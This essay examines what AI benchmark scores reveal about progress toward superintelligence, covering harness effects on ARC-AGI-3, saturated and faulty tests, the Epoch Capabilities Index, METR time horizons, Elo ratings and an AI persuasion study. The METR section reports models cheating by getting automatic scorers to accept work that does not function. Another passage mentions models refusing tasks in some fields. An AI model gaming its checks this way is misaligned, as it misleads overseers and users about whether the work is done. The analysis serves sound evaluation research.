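A harness is the software around a model during a test. It shows the model each new picture of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model on the same secret games with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the system condenses long histories.

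| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the software around the model mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The better runs also cost less, since the model did not have to work out the game again at every turn.

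OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness put its models at a disadvantage. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and a few brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI's researchers let the model keep its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

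The foundation had good reasons for a plain harness. It gives every company's model the same conditions and prevents people from building their own understanding of the games into the software. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness with "maximum human intelligence" built in. Its score of 95.3% on the public games measures how well the people who wrote it understood those games.

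The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no advice about the games. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with another company's model, but the 99.9% score is better for judging how near AI systems are to superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition covers whatever system does the thinking and the human testers were free to remember their own plans. A system can do the same things whether its memory is inside the model or in software next to it.

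Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own coverage did too. The two scores came from different test conditions. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a large gain, but much of the apparent jump came from changing the conditions.

### What full marks establish

OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model reached the ceiling of both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4. ARC Prize called the ARC-AGI-3 result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The two statements are compatible. A test is saturated when the best systems score so near its maximum that it no longer tells them apart. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored slightly lower at maximum effort than at high effort, and gaps that small probably don't reflect differences in ability.

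A perfect score on a benchmark, like 100% on the AGI score, gives only a lower bound on ability. A model that solves every Tier 4 problem might be barely able to solve them, or it might be able to solve much harder ones.

The number of questions also limits what a perfect score can show. Suppose a model solves all 43 problems, and the problems are a random sample of a larger collection. A standard rule of thumb in statistics divides 3 by the number of questions to get an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. The model could therefore still fail about 7% of the larger collection. The calculation doesn't cover harder problems or different kinds of problem, and claims of superintelligence are mostly about those.

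ARC-AGI-3 provides some information even about models that reach its maximum score, because the testers counted moves. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than models even after models learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that Astra's results contradicted this expectation.

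But a move count doesn't measure the thinking between moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses. Astra learned the games from less experience than people needed, but at more than 25 times the cost. Move counts also have a floor, since every level has a shortest solution.

Even at face value, Astra's lead in moves is over ordinary members of the public who played an unfamiliar game for a few minutes. Genewein and colleagues would require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts. The benchmark does not measure how such a group would do, though the group could hardly beat the shortest solution either.

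### Faulty questions

Errors in a test can make a model look worse than it is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction in June that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% at launch and 97.6% in September therefore come from different sets of problems. The true rise may have been a little smaller or larger than the difference between them, but faulty problems are unlikely to explain most of a gain of more than 90 points.

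Faulty problems matter more on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs (covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who repaired every fault correctly might therefore score only about 84%, not far above what Opus 4.5 had already scored.

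A score well above 84% could even be a sign that a model has memorized some of the answers. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembers the original programmer's repair can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct answers. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark "Flawed".

### Practice on similar questions

Researchers call a test contaminated when a model has seen its questions or answers in training. Keeping the questions secret prevents the simplest form of this, but a company can still train a model on questions of the same kind. For example, the model can generate new puzzles, solve them and check its answers with a program. Engineers can then train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, the model may have practiced everything a secret puzzle requires, even if it has never seen that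 puzzle.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened with its first two tests, perhaps unintentionally. Its evidence includes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as colour 3 and magenta as colour 6. ARC-AGI uses the same code, but the testers had mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. This shows that the model knew the format, which is unsurprising because many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles have been online since 2019. It doesn't show that anyone leaked the secret puzzles, or how much the practice improved the score.

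ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made its secret games unlike the public ones. Companies could still practise on games in general, and Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder compares Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when one game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way.

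ARC Prize attributed the gain on its own test to better reasoning. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Both could have contributed, but one private benchmark isn't enough to determine how much each did. This kind of check is still useful, because a model that has become better at unfamiliar games should improve on games from designers whose work it has never seen.

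### Questions that models failed

Benchmark designers often choose tasks because current models can't do them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". *Humanity's Last Exam* went further by testing each proposed question on several leading models and generally keeping it only if they failed. Choosing tasks this way leaves room to measure progress, but it also makes the starting score artificially low.

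Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions and the best model answers 600 correctly. The designer keeps only the other 400 as a benchmark, on which the model scores zero. A year later a new model can answer 900 of the original questions, including all of the first 600. It gets 300 of the 400 right, so its benchmark score is 75%. The best score on the full set rose from 60% to 90% that year, but someone who saw only the benchmark would think that AI had gone from nothing to 75%.

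Neither figure is wrong, but the benchmark score measures progress only on the questions that were hardest for one generation of models. Treating a score of zero as "no ability" makes the old model look much weaker than it was and exaggerates the new model's improvement.

### Exams and open-ended work

ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The same is true of a mathematics problem with one answer or a repair that a program can test. Much professional work has no answer key. A lawyer may have to decide which of a client's problems matters, and a scientist may have to drop an unproductive question.

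Newer tests are closer to such work, and models score much lower on them. GDPx, from the research company SemiAnalysis, has 206 difficult tasks in fields such as finance, law, biology and engineering. Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and Astra with 9.6%. Astra had scored nearly full marks on the tests of unfamiliar games and research mathematics.

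Low scores need the same caution as high ones. Some models refuse tasks in cybersecurity and biology for safety reasons, which lowers their scores even if they could do the work. When SemiAnalysis left out those fields and a set of tasks on AI behaviour, Astra moved up to first place. Playtech also gives no human score, and a single expert might do badly too on tasks ranging from law to engineering.

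Even within one field, results depend on the length and difficulty of the work. According to Google's own figures in ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か*, Astra scored 65.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 55.0% on FrontierSWE v2, a newer programming test, so both are well short of the maximum.

### What a series of saturated tests supports

Someone impressed by these results could accept every one of these problems and still argue that the results show real and fairly broad progress. Models have mastered abstract puzzles, unfamiliar games and research-level mathematics problems, and have become far better at repairing software. Different people wrote these tests, and the tests have different faults, so a wrong answer key in mathematics or practice on coloured grids can't explain the gains elsewhere. Without broad progress, it would take a great many separate accidents to produce all these gains.

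This is a good argument, and it defeats some specific claims. In March 2026 a sceptic could say that language models couldn't work out a game's rules and goal without instructions. Astra can, so the sceptic now has to name another obstacle or argue that the games were too simple.

The argument does not show how many obstacles remain. Suppose superintelligence requires either ten or a hundred abilities that models lacked in 2024. In both cases, designers would look for something models couldn't do, build a test for it, and replace the test once models had passed. After five saturated tests, the record would look the same whether half the obstacles were gone or only a twentieth.

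A new test with low scores can't show how far models are from superintelligence either, because designers look for tasks on which models score low. ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which are closer to what Good had in mind than any puzzle. A low first score on such a test would show that an obstacle remains, but not whether it is the last one.

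## Measures with no fixed maximum

Most benchmarks saturate within a few years. Researchers who want to track progress for longer, or extrapolate it, mostly use two other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number, which can keep rising as long as designers supply harder benchmarks. The time horizon, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that a model can complete. Neither measure has a maximum, so in principle both could keep rising past human level.

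### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together on one scale. Ho and colleagues work with a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to single questions, since many benchmarks don't publish those. They assume that the score depends on three numbers:

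score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2 scores 50%, one at 2.55 scores 75%, and one at 3.10 scores 90%. Each 0.55 increase in capability triples the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. Another increase of the same size would give 27:1, or about 96%. Under the formula, a rise from 90% to 96% therefore counts as the same amount of progress as a rise from 50% to 75%.

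The three numbers aren't known in advance, so a computer program searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That covers only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because nobody runs old models on new tests or new models on all the old ones.

An old and a new benchmark can be put on the same scale if some models have taken both. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and the old one has a difficulty of 0. An early model scores 73% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 1. A later model scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. The later model also scores 27% on the new benchmark, which puts the new benchmark's difficulty at 3. A third model takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. It is 2 units ahead of the first model, although the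 two have no test in common.

The comparison depends on an accurate estimate of the capability of the model tested on both benchmarks. If its developer had trained it specially for the old benchmark, that estimate would be too high, and so would the estimates of the new benchmark's difficulty and the third model's capability. Ho and colleagues reduce this risk by using many linking models and dropping any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They also compared benchmarks that large AI companies publicise with benchmarks the companies ignore. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, a small difference that could easily be chance.

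Epoch AI adjusts some scores before they enter the calculation. It counts the score that random guessing would produce as zero, so 25% on a test with four options per question becomes 0%. It also scales up scores on benchmarks with known errors. The first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had an error rate of 40%, so the best possible score was 60%, and a score of 30% counts as 50%.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

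The values up to 2025 in this table come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last one from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which Epoch AI says is 90% faster than in the two years before. It rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 16 points a year, so progress on this measure has stayed fast but has hardly sped up further.

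The speed-up in 2024 is likely but not certain. Ho and colleagues found a similar one with an automatic method for detecting changes in the trend, but on simulated data with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons, which are based on different tests, also show an acceleration, though Epoch AI estimates it at only 40% and dates it to October 2024.

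Individual scores are also uncertain. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to nearly half a year of progress at the recent rate, so the ranking of two models released a few months apart can be wrong.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is no longer that of the best available model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI reports that the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. How many ECI points that gain corresponds to depends on the benchmark's slope and difficulty.

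Ho and colleagues extended the trend in late 2025 and projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. Genewein and colleagues call this way of combining benchmarks a sound framework for extrapolation. Saying what a model at 4.4 could do is much harder than extending the trend. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but admit that it's unclear what tasks a system two such jumps ahead could perform.

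### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

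The conversion between the two scales is linear, like that between Celsius and Fahrenheit. In the original units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 points. GPT-4, at 1.60, is 0.21 units below Claude and converts to 125, close to its published 125.8. A capability of 4.4 would convert to about 192.

The ECI is at best an interval scale, on which differences have a meaning but ratios don't. Temperatures in Celsius form such a scale, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. Ratios have a meaning only on a scale with a true zero, such as weight. Astra's ECI score of 167 is a third higher than GPT-4's 125.8, but if Epoch AI had set its two reference models to 30 and 50, the scores would have been 67 and 25.8, and Astra's would have been about 2.6 times GPT-4's. "Halfway to superintelligence" has no meaning on an interval scale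 unless somebody fixes both a starting point and an end point.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the index should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this assumes that benchmark scores follow the S-shaped curve in the formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone don't determine which steps on the index are equal. The index may also not match users' impressions. On a version that includes older models, GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by about 1 unit and GPT-4 leads GPT-3 by only about 0.6, yet many people found the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 more impressive. Ho and colleagues warn that the data on early models are sparse.

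### Why the index has no mark for humans

Epoch AI fits the index to AI models only. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. To fit people and models on a single scale, the lab had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI. With those benchmarks included, one number could not describe both people and models, because they are good at different things.

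They then modelled each test-taker as having four abilities instead of one, which predicted missing scores far better. On scientific knowledge, the best models ranked above every human group. On work that takes many steps, they had just about reached the level of a skilled generalist by late August 2026. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below the experts.

These positions are uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores exist. The researchers had to set the program to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and even with that assumption, four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those four runs, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The lead in science is also less impressive than it sounds, because every model since 2023 is above all the human groups on that scale.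 The researchers attribute this to tests that reward recalling facts from a whole field more than doing research.

A mark for superintelligence would be harder still to set, because it would need scores from a system far above human level, or at least benchmarks that only such a system could pass. The method can't estimate how difficult those benchmarks are until some model makes progress on them. Hernández-Orallo argues more generally that a scale fitted to results cannot predict the difficulty of a question that nobody has solved. Ho and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem when nearly all their models scored close to zero on the newest benchmarks, which they think made the method overestimate how hard those benchmarks were.

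The same thing happens at the top of the scale. If a model scored 100% on every benchmark, raising its estimated capability would always improve the fit, so the data would set no upper limit on the estimate. Ho and colleagues' program would still produce a number, because it includes a small penalty for extreme values, but that number would depend on the penalty rather than the model. So although the ECI has no maximum in principle, it can only measure models that still fail a good part of at least one test.

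### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure does have units that people can understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's method ignores how long the model takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take only five minutes on a task that takes people two hours.

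The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR timed them. Software engineers attempted each task, usually about four times in total, and a program checked whether they had succeeded. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needed one hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long. METR used an expert's figure for the 29% of tasks where too few people succeeded or the timings were otherwise unusable.

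Each model attempts the same tasks several times. METR then fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, a reflects the model's ability, and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a ÷ b) minutes.

With a = 4.8 and b = 0.6, for example, the 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours, but the 80% horizon is about 52 minutes and the 99% horizon is just over one minute. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes the large gap between METR's 50% and 80% figures. A model with a four-hour 50% horizon would therefore be a poor choice for four-hour tasks that must be done right nearly every time.

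A model near its horizon, where its success rate is 50%, tends to solve some tasks every time and fail others every time. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task and found that 83% of these sets were all successes or all failures. If the attempts were independent, the figure should have been about 60%. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if the attempts were independent.

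### The main values and the doubling times

The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
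| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the trend might have sped up in 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates fall between these two. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

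A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, four months by 8, and 89 days by 17. The choice of doubling time depends mainly on whether one trusts a long record that includes very different kinds of model or a short one with few data points.

A model with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon, even though four hours is twice as long. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are all about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

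Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, much as the ECI does, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved estimates of the horizons did. METR's method seems to capture ability well, but the hours it reports are less exact than they look, at least for models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the different methods give nearly the same estimates.

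### Above 16 hours

METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks it usually completes and longer ones it usually fails. The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours. Once a model completes most of the long tasks too, its result depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumption that the fitted curve keeps its shape where there is no data to check it.

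In a June 2026 post, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the testers treated attempts in which the model had cheated. Cheating can mean, for instance, getting the automatic scorer to accept work that doesn't do the job. The estimate is higher if such attempts count as successes rather than failures. The upper figure is about 25 times the lower one, or 4.6 doublings, so the treatment of cheating made as much difference as a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR does not consider either figure robust.

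There is a reasonable case for the lower figure, which counts cheating as failure, because a client who asks for a working program has no use for one that gets a passing score without working. But this figure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating.

METR's published chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian, who wrote in October. It therefore leaves out Astra, which later saturated several of the hardest benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that METR was among the outside organisations that tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 before its release in November, but it gives no time horizon for the model. It describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and produced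 a prototype operating system that boots on a laptop. That would take one programmer far longer than 16 hours. But this was a single project, chosen and described by the company that sells the model, and calculating a success rate requires counting failures too.

### Tasks outside software

Critics object that the horizon describes little besides software work. METR's tasks also favour AI because a program can score all of them, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* points out that training by reward works best on such tasks. The paper adds that some tasks don't fit the pattern of AI doing worse on work that takes people longer, including some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics, and jobs that AI does quickly but would take people an extremely long time.

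METR has itself looked into the objection. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng repeated the analysis on other sets of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that, on questions about videos, Kwa and Cheng found little connection between how long people took and whether AI succeeded, and doubted that a time horizon made sense for such questions. A 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which used thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market, also found a weak connection.

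When success depends only weakly on task length, the horizon can be almost any length. A model with a = 0.4 and b = 0.05 in METR's formula succeeds about 60% of the time on one-minute tasks and 50% of the time on 256-minute tasks, so it has the same 50% horizon as the model in the earlier example. Raising a to 0.5 increases the success rate on one-minute tasks by only about two percentage points but quadruples the horizon to 1,024 minutes. Someone who saw only the horizons would greatly overestimate the model's improvement.

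The ECI provides some evidence that the rise in time horizons is not just a peculiarity of METR's tasks. It covers mathematics, science, language and images as well as programming, and Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on their scale explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index came out. At 15 points a year, this is a doubling every four months, in line with the estimates from METR's own data. But newer models score higher on both measures, which would produce a good part of this agreement anyway. The agreement is also not evidence about work that neither measure covers, such as running a hospital.

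### Extrapolating to a superintelligence

An extrapolation needs an end point as well as a rate. The ECI has no end point, but a time horizon can at least be compared with Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, which is to outperform tens of thousands of experts working on a problem for ten years. On the lowest reading, 10,000 experts working 2,000 hours a year each would put in 10,000 × 10 × 2,000 = 200 million hours over the ten years.

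Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon would have to double about 23.6 times to get from 16 hours to 200 million hours.

| Doubling time | Time for 23.6 doublings | Date, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 5.7 years | late 2031 |
| 4 months | 7.9 years | early 2034 |
| 7 months | 13.8 years | about the start of 2040 |

This arithmetic is an illustration, not a forecast. The number of experts hardly affects the answer. With 20,000 instead of 10,000, the horizon would have to double only once more, which adds between three and seven months. But the choice of doubling time changes the answer by eight years.

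The worst problem is that a research field of 10,000 people working for ten years divides its work into many tasks rather than doing one very long one. A career of 40 years contains about 80,000 working hours, which the horizon would reach after 12.3 doublings. The other 11.3 doublings cover tasks longer than anybody's working life, so no engineer could be timed on them. The field's 200 million hours of work would make about 1.2 million jobs of one month each, so many copies of a model with a one-month horizon might do most of the work long before the dates in the table. They might not if the hard part is choosing the right jobs and fitting the results together.

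The calculation also sets too low a standard. A model succeeds only half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, whereas Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to win reliably. With the curve from the earlier example, requiring 99% success would add 7.7 doublings, or about two and a half years at four months each. The horizon also doesn't measure how much better or faster than people a model is. Success on METR's tasks means doing the job that people did, while a superintelligence has to do it better and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

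No one can check the result along the way, because the longer tasks don't exist. Nguyen and Fithian think extending the task set beyond its present 30 hours would be difficult. They also see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the pattern of shorter ones. Difficulty might level off beyond a day, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, in which case horizons would rise sharply with little improvement in the models. Or difficulty might rise steeply, and horizons would stall while the models kept improving.

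Others who extend METR's trend stop much earlier. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, excludes models with horizons above 16 hours and extends the trend to tasks of one working year (2,000 hours), only seven doublings above that cutoff. It describes its dates as an extrapolation that holds only if the trend continues.

The trend may also change. Ho and colleagues mention that growth in computing power could slow, and that AI could speed up AI research. Either would alter the doubling time, but the table is based on a fixed doubling time over 23.6 doublings. The estimated doubling time changed even over the roughly eight doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview.

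## How to test abilities that no human has

People wrote the questions and answers for most of the tests behind these measures, so even a system far more capable than those people can get no more than full marks. It may also lose a point for a correct answer that the examiners didn't think of.

Examiners can set and mark some questions that they couldn't answer themselves, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a minute on paper and gives 8,051, but someone who sees only 8,051 and wants the two factors has to try one divisor after another. When the factors are hundreds of digits long, a laptop can still multiply them instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer.

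Testers have three main ways to measure abilities that no human has. They can let systems compete with each other, set problems that nobody has solved, or start from an answer and build a question of known difficulty around it.

### Contests and Elo ratings

A contest needs no answer key, because the opponent supplies the difficulty. Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which predict the share of the points a player will win, counting a draw as half a point:

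expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 0.76, 400 points gives 0.91 and 800 gives 0.99. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less. If the largest possible change is 10 points, a player who was 200 points ahead gains 10 × (1 − 0.76) = 2.4 points for a win and drops 7.6 for a loss.

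These ratings can continue past human level. Suppose the world champion is rated 2,800 and a program takes 99% of the points against the champion. The program's rating is then about 3,600. If a newer program takes 76% of the points against the first one, its rating is about 3,800, although it has never played a person. By the formula, the champion would get about one draw in 160 games against the newer program.

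Rating lists for chess programs are based on games between programs, so they compare programs with each other much more reliably than with human players. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* notes that matches between people and machines at chess and Go have become pointless because the machines always win.

Elo has limits even in chess. The formula assumes that skill lies on a single scale, so it would fail for three programs that beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Ratings also bunch together as play approaches perfection, because the games all end in draws.

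Most kinds of work have no such contest. A contest needs opponents, a result that nobody disputes and enough games to even out luck. Doctors, for example, don't play against each other. A tester could give two doctors similar patients, but would need to know which patients got the better treatment, and that again requires an answer key. The tester could also ask judges to choose between two answers, as some AI rankings do, but the ranking would only be as reliable as the judges.

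### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Persuasion is an exception, because testers can measure it by how much the audience's views change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

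The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion on the 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
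|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

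On this scale, the elite debaters, who were some of the best in the world, were 3.6 points ahead of random members of the public. The AI was ahead of the debaters by even more, 4.6 points.

Much of that lead came from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it tied with the coached debaters. The slower AI also made only about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness almost exactly. In Bostrom's terms, this looks like a speed advantage over elite debaters, with no sign of a quality advantage, though the effect on readers is the same either way.

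In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The study also covers only text conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested, as might anyone the listener already trusts.

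Still, the method isn't limited to human-level abilities. Testers could use it to compare two future models even if both were far more persuasive than any person.

### Problems nobody has solved

Mathematicians have many unsolved questions, and a correct proof settles one no matter who finds it. Checking proofs by hand is slow, so AI researchers increasingly use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of a Lean proof.

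*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turned such questions into a benchmark. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and 652 were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list, chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult, which gave 68 statements to prove or disprove. If a person solved any of them, the solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no internet access.

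| Who tried, and how | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (an early version), standard budget | 2 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, standard budget | 0 of 68 each |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts, including some with larger budgets | 5 of 68 |
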